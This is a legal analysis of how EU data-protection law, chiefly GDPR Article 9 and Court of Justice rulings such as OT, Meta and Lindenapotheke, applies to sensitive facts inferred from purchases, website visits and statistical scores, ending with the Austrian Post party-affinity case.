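# Legal limits on inferring sensitive personal information

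## Sensitive data, ordinary data and inference

European data-protection law gives extra protection to a short list of facts about people, including their health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies can often infer such facts without asking. The usual example is Target, an American retail chain that wanted to find pregnant customers before they started buying baby products. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, retells the story from a 2012 *New York Times* article by Charles Duhigg. Target's algorithm identified likely pregnancies from purchases such as unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins. One father complained about the baby advertisements his family was getting, and learned only later that his teenage daughter was pregnant.

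A hospital that records a pregnancy is handling health data and must meet strict conditions under European law. That law did not govern Target's predictions about which of its American customers were pregnant. Even if it had, it would not have been obvious whether the same conditions applied, because Target had only purchase records and a statistical model.

The relevant law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018. It defines its basic terms broadly. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including a loyalty-card number linked to a list of purchases. Processing is any operation on such data, from collection to erasure. The controller is whoever decides why and how the data are processed (here, the shop). Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate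 something about a person, and the definition's examples include predicting health, interests and behaviour.

The GDPR does not define inferences separately, so it helps to sort personal data by how the controller got them. Disclosed data come from the person, such as a due date typed into a pregnancy app. Observed data are records a service makes of people's activity, such as purchases, page visits and locations. Inferred data are what someone derives or predicts from other data, such as Target's pregnancy estimates. Source data are the ordinary data an inference starts from.

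### Predicting a trait from purchases

A company can build a predictor of sensitive traits without knowing in advance which products matter. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) describes a small predictor built from the purchase histories of 4,248 American Amazon customers who had also answered a survey about their race, age, health and habits. The researchers turned each history into a row with a position for each of 1,619 product categories, entering a one if the customer had bought anything in that category and a zero if not. The label was the customer's survey answer, such as yes or no to diabetes. A program received 80 per cent of the rows with their labels and searched for the boundary that best separated yes from no. The researchers then tested it on the other 20 per cent, whose labels it had never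 seen.

Applying the finished model to a new customer requires only her purchase records, and she does not have to fill in a survey. The link between shopping and diabetes comes from other people's disclosures, which she cannot control.

Berke and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a simpler model in which the link is easier to see. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

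where p is the probability of the trait and each x is one of the ones and zeros. Buying something in category j multiplies the odds of having the trait by e to the power bⱼ, the odds ratio. Sharps disposal containers, which diabetics commonly use, had an odds ratio above 7 for diabetes. In the sample 516 people had answered yes and 3,720 no, which makes odds of about 0.14, or a probability of 12 per cent. Multiply those odds by 7 and the probability comes to about 49 per cent. So one of the most telling purchases in the data takes an otherwise average customer roughly to a coin toss. For race there are fewer dominant signals, and the model adds up many weak ones. Pickles, for instance, counted towards a customer being White and against their being Black.

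The researchers scored their models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. For race, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on the group. For diabetes it was only 0.61, but the survey question covered the whole household, so a customer could be labelled as having diabetes because a spouse had it. Among customers who lived alone and did not share their account, the AUC for diabetes rose to 0.82.

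The best-known study of this kind dates from 2013, when Kosinski and colleagues predicted traits from the Facebook likes of some 58,000 users. Their AUC for cigarette use was 0.73, which Berke and colleagues matched using the purchases of far fewer people. Other figures from the Facebook study are often reported in a misleading form. Solove reports that the researchers inferred party affiliation correctly 85 per cent of the time and race 95 per cent of the time, but those figures are also AUC values. AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of people, not the share of people it labels correctly, and the gap between the two can be large when a trait is uncommon. If 120 of 1,000 customers have diabetes, and a model identifies three quarters of them while wrongly flagging a quarter of everyone else (roughly what an AUC of 0.82 allows), it flags 90 people with diabetes and 220 without, so about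 seven in ten of the people it flags do not have the condition.

Newer systems can infer sensitive information from less structured data than a list of likes or purchases. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) recruited 465 people to run an app that sent a language model their contacts, calendar entries, current location and at most ten photos each. From this small part of what a phone holds, the model could often correctly guess private information about the users and people in their social circle. Seeing the guesses significantly changed what participants said they would be willing to share in future.

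### The list in Article 9

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exemption applies. Its wording varies with the kind of fact.

| Wording | Kind of fact |
|---|---|
| data "revealing" | ethnic or racial origin, political opinions, religion or philosophical belief, membership of a trade union |
| data "concerning" | health, sex life, sexual orientation |
| data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone | biometric data |
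| no qualification | genetic data |

Article 9 lists no other categories. Sex was the easiest trait to predict in the Amazon data, with an AUC of about 0.9, but it is not on the list. Neither are income and location, however private people may consider them.

Whether predictions are covered depends heavily on the words "revealing" and "concerning". Data reveal a fact if somebody can learn the fact from them, even if the data appear to be about something else, such as a standing order to a mosque. "Concerning" seems narrower, since a receipt for cotton balls concerns cotton balls even if it helps to predict a pregnancy. But the GDPR defines health data as data related to a person's health "which reveal information about his or her health status", so the wider term applies to health data as well. The GDPR has no such definition for sex life and sexual orientation, but in 2022 the Court of Justice,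 the Union's highest court, interpreted those categories broadly too.

In ordinary speech, one can "reveal" only what is true, so a model that marks a healthy person as diabetic has revealed nothing. The wording also leaves open how strong the link between the data and the sensitive trait must be, and the sharps container example shows that even strong signals can leave plenty of doubt.

A photograph of a face counts as biometric special category data only if the controller uses technical processing to identify someone from it. Under Recital 51, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, photographs are not automatically special category data. Quinn and Malgieri (2022), in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, call this a purpose-based test and describe the rest of the list as mainly context-based, meaning that whether data are sensitive depends on what someone could infer from them,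 given the other data and technical means available. A context-based test covers more data as models improve, even if the law's text stays the same. A purchase history that was ordinary data in 1995 may be sensitive now. The biometric heading does not cover a program that guesses ethnicity from faces without identifying anyone. If Article 9 applies to that program, it is because the data reveal ethnic origin.

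### Why these facts

The two verbs are older than the GDPR. Convention 108, the 1981 convention on *Automatic Processing of Personal Data*, already referred to data "revealing" racial origin, political opinions and religious or other beliefs, and data "concerning" health or sexual life. It is a convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Quinn and Malgieri recount that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in privacy guidelines issued shortly before, doubted that any set of data would be considered sensitive everywhere.

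The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) says that harm generally depends on the context in which data are used, not on their contents. It makes an exception for a few categories whose processing is "as such likely to lead to encroachments on individual rights and interests". Inference is hard to fit into this division, because the contents of Target's receipts were harmless and only their use made them sensitive. But the report defines the categories broadly. Data revealing beliefs include activities that result from those beliefs, and health data include information about a person's future health, which has to be a forecast. The report was never an authoritative interpretation, even of the convention, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the protection only ever covered facts people had disclosed.

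The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) made the list binding on every member state and added ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. Member states could add further categories, and some did, for example genetic data. The GDPR added genetic data, biometric data and sexual orientation, and stopped member states from adding categories of their own. They may still attach further conditions to genetic, biometric and health data.

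Lawmakers have given two main reasons for protecting sensitive data specially. The first is to prevent discrimination. United Nations guidelines of 1990 justified special protection because such data were likely to lead to "unlawful or arbitrary discrimination". This cannot be the whole explanation, because the GDPR's list does not match discrimination law. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, compared it with the United Kingdom's Equality Act and found that the GDPR leaves out age, sex and marital status but includes political opinions and union membership. The second reason is that the data are closely tied to fundamental rights. The Directive described them as "capable by their nature of infringing fundamental freedoms or privacy", and recital 51 of the GDPR uses similar wording. Quinn and Malgieri argue from the case law of the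 European Court of Human Rights that a general regime for all personal data would not be enough and that sensitive data need their own rules.

There is good reason to cover wrong inferences if the list of sensitive data exists to prevent discrimination, but less if it exists to protect intimate truths. A landlord who turns a woman away because a model wrongly marked her as pregnant has treated her just as badly as if the model had been right. An intrusion into her private life is harder to see when the supposed secret is false.

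### Two permissions and a fine

A controller that wants to process special category data must satisfy two provisions of the GDPR. Article 6(1) requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data. There are six, including consent, performance of a contract and the controller's "legitimate interests", which allow processing unless the person's interests outweigh them. Article 9(2) also requires one of ten exemptions. In the Union, this double requirement rests partly on recital 51, under which the general conditions for lawful processing still apply. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in amended form after leaving the Union, and has since written the double requirement into its own *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*.

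Article 9(2) contains no exemption for legitimate interests, and Veale and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important difference between special category data and other personal data. Most of the exemptions suit hospitals, employers and public bodies. In *Explaining special category data*, Rijo (2026) writes that explicit consent is the only realistic option in online advertising. So a shop can often analyse ordinary purchase data after weighing the interests involved itself, but it will usually need its customers' explicit consent if the data count as health data.

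Breaches of Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR carry the same maximum fine of 20 million euros or, for a business, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main benefit to a company of keeping its data out of Article 9 is therefore that it can use the data without asking people for consent.

### Where the law could apply

If a European shop predicted pregnancy from customers' purchases, as Target did, the ban might apply to the source data (the receipts), the inference (running the model) or the resulting label (the pregnancy score). The practical consequences differ a good deal between the three.

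If receipts count as health data because they reveal a customer's health, the shop needs an exemption just to keep them, even if it never runs a model. This protects customers before anyone infers anything, including from a later owner or a thief with better software. It could also cover almost every long purchase history, since enough receipts nearly always allow someone to infer something sensitive. Solove concludes that it becomes "nearly impossible" to decide which data are sensitive.

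Applying the ban to the score is a more modest step. A score linked to a customer is information relating to her, and so personal data. This is true even if the score is wrong, because the duty to erase or correct inaccurate personal data would make little sense if inaccurate data were not personal data. In 2018 Veale and colleagues already treated inferred special category data as special category data. Whether a database field falls into that category is less clear when it reads "0.49" than when it reads "pregnant".

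Inferring is processing, and it fits the definition of profiling. But Article 9(1) bans processing certain kinds of data, so it covers running the model only if the input or output is data of those kinds. If the score counts as such data, the shop needs its exemption before it runs the model, because producing the score is already processing.

Some systems never produce a score for the sensitive trait. Veale and colleagues point out that an inference is simple to recognise when an honest controller trains a model to predict a protected trait, but much harder when the trait is buried among the features of a model built for something else. The shop could train its model to predict who will respond to an advertisement for prams. The model would find many of the same women without any field containing the word "pregnant". A rule that covered only labels would miss that system, and the customers'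 protection would then depend on whether their receipts already reveal a pregnancy.

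## When data reveal a sensitive fact: the Court of Justice's rulings

Whether a customer's receipts reveal a pregnancy is a question of EU law, on which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority. A national court that is unsure what EU law means pauses its case and sends questions to the CJEU, which answers them in general terms. The national court then applies the answers to the facts and decides the case.

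The CJEU developed its interpretation of Article 9 in disputes about a parish website, a Lithuanian anti-corruption register, Facebook's tracking of its users, a pharmacy on Amazon and a list of banned athletes. No case about a shop doing what Target did has reached the Court.

### An injured foot

In *Lindqvist*, the earliest of these cases, the sensitive fact was stated outright. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda, and at the end of 1998 she set up web pages for parishioners on her home computer. She also wrote about her colleagues there, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. She removed the pages after learning that some colleagues disliked them. A prosecutor still charged her, and Legal Guide's *Privacy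 Issues* says the charges included processing sensitive personal data, for the remark about the foot.

The Swedish court asked whether that remark was health data under the 1995 Directive. The CJEU answered that it was, and in paragraph 50 it interpreted "data concerning health" widely to cover every aspect of a person's health, physical or mental.

*Lindqvist* widened the range of facts that count as health data to include even a minor injury. But the colleague's condition was stated explicitly on the page, so the Court did not have to consider how indirectly data may point to such a fact.

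### A partner's name

It did so nearly nineteen years later, in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). OT (the Court replaces names with initials) ran a publicly funded environmental body in Lithuania. Lithuanian law required people in such posts to file a declaration of private interests, including the name of their spouse, cohabitee or partner. To deter corruption, the Chief Official Ethics Commission published most of each declaration on its website. OT did not file one, and the Commission found him in breach. He challenged the decision in court, arguing among other things that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he would have to name.

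The Lithuanian law barred the Commission from publishing "special personal data", which covered beliefs, health and sex life, and did not require declarants to list membership of political parties or trade unions. Neither exception covered a partner's name. The regional administrative court in Vilnius noticed that such a name could show that the declarant lived with someone of the same sex, and asked the Court of Justice whether Article 9 applied to publishing it.

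The CJEU accepted that the data were not "inherently" sensitive (paragraph 119). It defined the issue as whether Article 9 covers data that can reveal someone's sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" (paragraph 120).

The wording of Article 9 weighed against the Court's eventual answer. In paragraph 123 of its judgment, the Court agreed with its Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, that "reveal" covers facts that emerge only after some deduction or cross-referencing. It also agreed that "concerning", the term that applies to sexual orientation, seems to require a more direct link. On that reading alone, Article 9 would have covered data that hinted at someone's politics but not data that hinted at their sexual orientation.

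The Court then turned to context, concluding in paragraph 124 that a distinction between the two kinds of category would be inconsistent with the GDPR's definition of health data and with recital 35, both of which use "reveal". This argument is weak on its own because the definition covers only health, and one could equally argue that lawmakers who wrote no such definition for sexual orientation meant the narrower term to apply to it.

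The argument from purpose is stronger. The GDPR aims to protect private life to a high level (paragraph 125), and Article 9 exists because processing sensitive data can interfere particularly seriously with fundamental rights (paragraph 126). The Court concluded in paragraph 127 that excluding data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly would compromise the effectiveness of the whole regime. If Article 9 covered only the statement that a man is gay, an authority could still tell the public by publishing his husband's name.

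The Court ruled in paragraph 128 that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person" on the authority's website is processing of special category data. Under this idea of indirect revelation, data reveal a sensitive fact if someone can deduce it from them by comparison or cross-referencing. The English versions of the judgments use "comparison", "cross-referencing" and "collation", but the Court appears to mean the same test by all three.

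Two features of the case limit the conclusions one can draw from it. First, the deduction was almost as safe as a deduction can be, since it needed only a name and the common knowledge that people mostly live with partners of a sex they are attracted to. Second, the Court did not need Article 9 to keep partners' names off the website, because it had already held in paragraph 116 that EU law precluded legislation requiring their publication online, which went further than the fight against corruption required. The Court's second answer, on Article 9, mattered more to everyone else who holds data from which a reader could infer something sensitive.

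### Visits to websites

Facebook is such a holder on a very large scale. It earns its money from advertising tailored to each user, based partly on what people do outside Facebook. Operators of other websites and apps build in tools from Meta, Facebook's owner, which uses them to collect data about visits and link the data to the visitor's Facebook account. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from doing this without users' consent, on the ground that it was abusing its dominant position. Meta challenged the decision, and the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf asked the CJEU whether collecting, linking or using such data counts as processing special category data when the websites are, for example, gay dating sites, political party sites or health-related sites.

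In July 2023, the CJEU ruled in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that the test is whether the data allow information in one of the listed categories to be revealed, about the user or anyone else (paragraph 68). If someone spends a week reading a site for relatives of dementia patients, the sensitive information is probably about a parent, but the Court's reading does not exclude it from protection for that reason.

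The most important holding in the case for anyone who predicts traits is in paragraph 69, where the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the controller is trying to obtain sensitive information. The Court explained in paragraph 70 that processing such data creates significant risks to people's rights, and that Article 9 is meant to prohibit it "irrespective of its stated purpose".

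Data can therefore "reveal" something about a person even if it is untrue. If a straight journalist visits a gay dating site to research an article, Article 9 covers the record of his visit even though it suggests something false about him. This result fits the aim of preventing discrimination better than the aim of keeping intimate truths private, although the Court spoke only of risks to fundamental rights and did not choose between the two aims. Meta also could not rely on the fact that its tools record visits to sites of every kind without singling out the sensitive ones.

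But paragraph 69 deals only with false conclusions, and a false conclusion can still be well supported. The Court did not hold that any suspicion, however weak, turns data into special category data. In paragraph 72, it left the Düsseldorf court to determine whether the data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, either alone or once Meta had linked them to the users' accounts. It added that visits may do so "in certain cases", even if the user types nothing into the site. The formal answer in paragraph 73 has the same condition, since it treats collecting, linking and using data about visits to such sites as processing of special category data where that processing allows information in a listed category to be revealed. Many people read the websites of parties they would never vote for, and the Court did not hold that every visit to a party's website is data about political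 opinions.

Meta's records mix all sorts of visits, an issue the Court addressed separately. Under paragraph 89, Article 9 covers an entire dataset if the controller collects it "en bloc", cannot separate the items at the time of collection, and the dataset contains at least one sensitive item. The controller then needs an exemption for the whole dataset. Although this rule appears in the Court's preliminary observations on the questions about Meta's legal bases, rather than in its answer on the scope of Article 9, the Court stated it without reservation.

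This paragraph of the judgment may cost a company with millions of records more than any other, because one sensitive item can bring many harmless ones under the ban. It also gives the company a reason to sort its data early, since the rule applies only where the data cannot be separated at collection. Sorting works well enough for visits to a gay dating site, which a company can block using a list of addresses. It works much less well when the sensitive fact emerges only from many items together, as race did in the Amazon purchase histories that Berke and colleagues studied. Race could still have been predicted from those histories with the pickles removed. The Court wrote about "at least one sensitive data item" and did not discuss datasets in which no single item is sensitive.

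The Court rejected one possible defence for Meta, holding that people do not "manifestly" make data about their visits public merely by visiting a site.

### Medicines that may be for someone else

The next case, the CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024), concerned purchase data. The owner of a German pharmacy of that name had been selling medicines through Amazon's marketplace since 2017, including only those that need no prescription but that only pharmacies may sell. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and any details required for the product. A rival pharmacist sued under unfair-competition law, arguing that the orders contained health data and that the seller had to get customers' consent first. He won in two courts, and the seller appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

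The referring court was not sure that the orders were health data. A prescription names a patient, but someone who buys medicine without a prescription may want it for another person whom the seller cannot identify. The court thought the wording of the GDPR did not settle the matter, but it recognised that *OT* might support a broad interpretation, under which an order could be health data even if it was "merely probable" that the customer would take the medicine.

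Advocate General Szpunar advised against going that far. His *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024) addressed the health data question first because, if the orders contained no such data, the rival's complaint would fail and the Court would not need to decide whether competitors may sue over GDPR breaches. LexisNexis' *CJEU Advocate General opinion* (2024) reports that he concluded that orders for non-prescription medicines are not data concerning health. He thought they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the health of the person who placed the order.

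The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, disagreed in October 2024. Starting from the rule in *OT*, it stated in paragraph 83 that data are health data if they can reveal something about a person's health through collation or deduction. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR*, the Court found that an order for medicine can do this because it allows "a link" between the product, its therapeutic use and an identifiable person. The Court saw no basis for treating non-prescription medicines differently. In paragraph 89, quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, it again relied on purpose, reasoning that the narrower reading would conflict with Article 9's aim of giving greater protection against particularly serious interference with private life.

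Under paragraph 90, the orders are health data even if there is only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicines are for the customer, who may be buying them for someone else.

Szpunar's worry has some merit. Someone who buys painkillers to keep at home reveals almost nothing about her health, and a rule that treats her order like a hospital file may seem excessive. But his distinction between prescription and non-prescription medicines is also hard to defend. Whether a medicine needs a prescription depends largely on how safe it is to take without a doctor's advice, which has little to do with how private the ailment is. An order for thrush cream can be more embarrassing than a prescription for antibiotics. The Court chose a rule that covers the whole class of products. Asking the national judge to look at each product in turn would have been more precise, but much harder for a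 pharmacy to apply.

Härting, a German law firm, calls the resulting interpretation of Article 9 "extremely broad". It is certainly broader than *OT*, because the Court now openly accepted uncertainty. The kind of uncertainty still matters, however. Each medicine had a known use, and the German court doubted who would take it. With Target's lotion, the doubt is whether there is a pregnancy at all. One can argue that this difference is irrelevant, because what matters in both cases is how likely the customer is to have the condition. The Court did not have to decide that and did not say how high "a certain degree" is.

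### Doping bans

The Court's Grand Chamber considered health data again in *Case C-474/24* (July 2026). This time it found that much of the material before it was not health data.

Four athletes had received bans under Austrian anti-doping rules, some for a fixed period and some for life. NADA Austria, the national anti-doping agency, lists such bans on its website with the athlete's name and sport, the rule broken and the dates of the ban. The legal committee that decides cases at first instance publishes the same information in press releases, which also name the prohibited substance. The athletes asked both bodies to remove their names and sports. Both refused, and the Austrian data protection authority rejected the athletes' complaints. The athletes then went to the Federal Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU whether the information was health data.

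Austrian law already required the two bodies to publish the reasons for a ban in a way that allowed no conclusions about the athlete's health. So the main issue, as in *OT*, was what a stranger could work out from a published record.

In paragraphs 57 to 60, the Court repeated the test from *Lindenapotheke* without weakening it. Health data include information about past, current and future health, the term must be interpreted broadly, and it is "sufficient" that the data are capable of revealing such information through collation or deduction. The Court then applied the test in three steps.

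1. If the publication does not mention the substance or method, or its category, nothing in it allows a reader, in principle, to connect the ban with the athlete's health (paragraph 65).
2. Naming a substance found in the athlete's body is "generally insufficient" as well, even as regards future health (paragraph 66).
3. The name of the substance may reveal something about health when a reader combines it with other information (paragraph 67). The Court's example in paragraph 68 is an athlete who takes a banned substance because of a specific medical condition but never applied for the exemption that allows therapeutic use.

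Under the Court's formal answer in paragraph 73, information that someone broke a doping rule and received a ban is in principle not health data. It becomes health data if it names the substance or method, or its category, and if that reference, combined with other information about the person, can reveal something about their health. The Austrian court has to check whether the committee's press releases meet these conditions.

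This seems to conflict with *Lindenapotheke*. An order for hay-fever tablets is health data even though the customer may never take them, while a laboratory finding that an athlete had a drug in their body generally is not. The best explanation is that the two facts support different conclusions. People normally buy medicine to treat an ailment, but athletes who take banned substances normally want to win, so the substance points to cheating much more strongly than to illness. The Court did not explain its reasoning in terms of probability, but the reasoning makes most sense that way. Data do not become sensitive merely because an innocent or medical explanation is possible.

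The remark about future health could matter a good deal for predictions. Doping can damage an athlete's health, as the Austrian statute recognises, so a positive test is presumably evidence about the athlete's risk of illness. Recital 35 of the GDPR lists "disease risk" as an example of health information. The Court nevertheless found the name of the substance generally insufficient, which seems to mean that a fact does not count as health data merely because it raises the odds of a later illness. Otherwise records of smoking, drinking and dangerous sports would all be health data. But the Court gave no reasons in paragraph 66, and it would be risky to rely heavily on one sentence about athletes.

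So the 2026 judgment confirms the test and limits its reach. Data outside Article 9 are still personal data. In paragraph 96, the Court called even NADA's list, which names no substance, a serious interference with private life, because it stigmatises the athlete and anyone in the world can read it. Under the ordinary rules, the publication must therefore be proportionate to its purpose. If the athletes' data are not health data, the athletes lose Article 9's additional prohibition on processing, which has only a short list of exemptions.

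### Where the rulings stop

These judgments settle that source data can be special category data before anyone has drawn the sensitive conclusion. The clearest example is the data about OT's partner, which had never appeared on the website because OT had not filed a declaration. The judgments also settle that the rule extends beyond health and sexual orientation. The formal answer in *OT* mentions only sexual orientation, but the one in *Meta* refers to all the categories in Article 9(1).

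None of the cases directly concerned a score produced by a statistical model. *Meta* came closest. The Court noted in paragraph 27 that Facebook's advertising depends on "automated production of detailed profiles", but the Düsseldorf court had asked about the visits, and the Court did not examine what Meta's systems predicted from them.

There is a good argument that such predictions must be covered. If a list of website visits is special category data because somebody could conclude from it that a user is gay, it would be strange to exclude a database entry that records that conclusion. The entry is more explicit than the visits and easier to misuse. After paragraph 69 of *Meta*, the controller cannot object that the entry might be wrong.

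The argument works best for a plain label. It is weaker for a number, because a low score may not support the sensitive conclusion. If a model gives a customer a 12 per cent chance of having diabetes, and 12 per cent of all customers have it, the score adds no information about her in particular. *Lindenapotheke* shows that the conclusion need not be certain, but under the doping case a mere possibility is not enough. Most scores fall between certainty and mere possibility, and Austrian courts have considered some of them in a dispute about the political leanings of named people.

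It is also unclear what kind of reasoning counts as an "intellectual operation". The phrase suggests a person thinking, and in all these cases an ordinary reader could follow the reasoning in a step or two, from a partner's name to a sexual orientation or from a medicine to an ailment. A model that weighs 1,619 product categories can draw inferences that no reader could draw by looking at the receipts. Its output probably still falls under Article 9, because protection would otherwise shrink as methods of inference improved, and the Court has justified its broad reading by the need to keep protection effective. In *Meta*, software also did the collecting and linking, and the Court never asked whether an employee had looked at the data. But the Court has not yet said explicitly that statistical correlation is a form of deduction.

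The judgments also leave unclear who must be able to make the deduction, and with what other information. In *OT*, any visitor to a public website could make it. In *Meta*, the Court looked at the data together with the Facebook accounts to which Meta itself had linked them. In the doping case, it referred to "other information concerning that person" without saying who must have it. The GDPR addresses a similar question when it defines whether a person is identifiable. Under recital 26, one considers all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. The Court has not applied that standard to Article 9 in any of these judgments. A small shop that keeps receipts but has no model to analyse them may therefore wonder whether they are sensitive because a data broker could analyse them.

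Under current case law, a European equivalent of Target could argue that its receipts do not reveal information about health. Unscented lotion and cotton balls have no therapeutic use that links them to pregnancy in the way that a medicine is linked to an ailment, so a single receipt probably reveals nothing about health in the Court's sense. Sharps containers are a harder case because they are linked to diabetes. A long purchase history is the kind of combined information that the Court had in mind when it left the question open in the doping case. The shop's argument would be much weaker if it used its model to calculate a pregnancy score and stored that score under each customer's name.

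## Statistical guesses about named people: the Austrian Post case

Austria's national postal company, Österreichische Post AG (Austrian Post), also sells addresses to advertisers. From 2017 it calculated party affinities for the people in its address database, and it stored these scores under the names of about 2.2 million people. Each score estimated how likely a named person was to be interested in a given party's election advertising. The company had never asked these people about their politics or seen them visit a party's website or attend a rally.

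In the cases before the Court of Justice, the disputed data started with something particular to the person, such as an order for medicine or a partner's name. Austrian Post had only ordinary details such as age and address, which it combined with what other people had told pollsters. The case therefore tests whether Article 9 covers a purely statistical prediction.

The scores led to three sets of proceedings. In January 2019, after media reports that Austrian Post was selling data on people's politics, the Austrian data protection authority opened an investigation. In February it ordered the company to stop, and later that year it imposed a fine. Challenges to both decisions went to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court. Some of the people concerned also sued in the civil courts, where the Supreme Court is the highest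 court.

### From an opinion poll to a name

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), the final judgment on the order to stop, describes the company's undisputed four-step method for making the scores.

1. Polling institutes working for Austrian Post surveyed people anonymously. They asked about interest in the parties' election advertising, and about age, formal education, income and place of residence.
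2. Austrian Post used the sociodemographic details and the place of residence to define marketing groups.
3. For each group, it calculated how likely a member was to be interested in advertising from each of five parties. It used the survey answers and regional election results.
4. It put each named person into the matching group and gave them the group's probabilities, expressed for each party as "very low", "low", "high" or "very high".

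Suppose the institutes had questioned 200 women in their thirties with university degrees in one city, and 60 had been interested in advertising from the Greens. The group's score for that party would start at 30 per cent. The company might adjust the score up or down using the city's election results, and would then turn it into a label. Every woman in the database who matched the group would get the same label, including one who never votes and one who is a councillor for another party. A woman's label could change because she turned forty or moved to another district, even if she had done nothing political.

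In describing the calculation, the court also mentioned religious affiliation, which is itself special category data. The court did not say where the company got this information or discuss it further.

Austrian Post asked none of these people for consent. It sold the labels with names, addresses and dates of birth, and the parties used them to avoid sending material to people unlikely to want it.

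### Whether a group average is personal data

Austrian Post's first defence was that the scores were not personal data and so fell outside the GDPR. It argued that a party affinity described an anonymous marketing group, not an individual, and that assigning someone to the group produced at most a conjecture about them. If a conjecture counted as personal data, the company added, publishing election results would be unlawful, because they also allow people to place a particular resident in a group of voters.

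This argument has some merit. If 30 per cent of a group is interested in Green advertising, that figure is a statistic about the group and is the same for every member. The legal scholar Knyrim called the scores abstract averages that the company merely "ascribed" to people, in the Austrian journal *ecolex* in 2019, and a civil court of first instance agreed.

The Federal Administrative Court did not. According to *Austria*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the November 2020 ruling, the court used three criteria from Opinion 4/2007 of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that issued guidance before the GDPR. Under these criteria, information can relate to a person through its content, if it is a statement about them; through its purpose, if somebody means to use it to evaluate them or treat them in a certain way; or through its effect, if using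 it is likely to affect their rights and interests.

The court found that the score was linked to the person by its content, purpose and effect. Attaching the score to a name made a statement about that person, even though nobody knew their real opinion. The statement was not random, because it was based on correlations in surveys and election results. The score's purpose was to avoid wasted advertising, and its effect was to determine who received a party's material.

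The Court of Justice had adopted the same criteria in *Nowak* (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his examination script. It held that any kind of information, including opinions and assessments, can be personal data if it is linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comments on a candidate's answer are therefore the candidate's personal data.

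Austrian Post relied on an earlier case, *YS* (C-141/12), which concerned people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. The Court of Justice held in that case that the facts about an applicant are personal data, but that an official's legal analysis of the application is not in itself personal data. *YS* was probably the company's best authority, because it separates data about a person from somebody else's reasoning about those data. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not find the two situations comparable. Austrian Post had processed the result of an evaluation, and that result was a statement about a particular person's political leanings.

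The clearest answer to the argument about groups came from the Supreme Court in April 2021, in civil case 6 Ob 35/21x, which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof quotes at length. The court said that statistics are not personal data if they no longer allow conclusions about an individual, which depends partly on the size of the group. It then distinguished between describing a group and marking an individual as a member of it. An advertiser who assigns the residents of a street a certain level of spending power, because of the kind of people who live there, has marked individuals.

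The comparison with election results fails for the same reason. A table of results by district contains no names. A reader who knows where somebody lives could use it to guess how that person votes, but its publisher has not made that link, whereas Austrian Post had linked each person by name to a guess about their politics.

Austrian Post's business also supports the view that the scores are about individuals. Political parties can get group averages from any pollster. They paid Austrian Post for labels attached to names and addresses because they wanted to treat one resident differently from her neighbour, which requires a score about that resident.

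The Verwaltungsgerichtshof added that it makes no difference whether the assessment is accurate. Its reasoning also applies well beyond politics. Even a crude statistical guess such as "probably owns a dog" is personal data once a company attaches it to a name. Most such labels are subject only to the GDPR's ordinary rules, because the stricter ones apply only if the label is also special category data.

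### Whether only the person can reveal an opinion

The German text of Article 9 covers data from which political opinions *hervorgehen* ("emerge"). Austrian Post argued that no opinion could emerge from its scores, because it had neither collected them from the people concerned nor derived them from their behaviour. Knyrim had also read the verb to mean that only something that comes from the person can "emerge". The company warned that any other reading would stretch the special categories beyond what the legislature had wanted.

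Under this reading, Article 9 would not cover a file containing an informer's report that a neighbour is a communist, because the information comes from the informer and the neighbour may have said nothing to anybody. That would be an odd gap, and the wording does not require it. The German sentence says that the opinion emerges from the data, but nothing in it specifies where the data must come from.

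The Supreme Court reasoned that if Article 9 is meant to protect people from serious discrimination, it has to cover suspected political preferences as well as real ones, because processing either carries the same risk.

Austrian Post had put the claimant in that case in the target group for advertising from the FPÖ, Austria's right-wing populist Freedom Party. The Supreme Court held that this entry "unquestionably" showed the opinion attributed to the claimant, at least when read together with the entries for the other parties.

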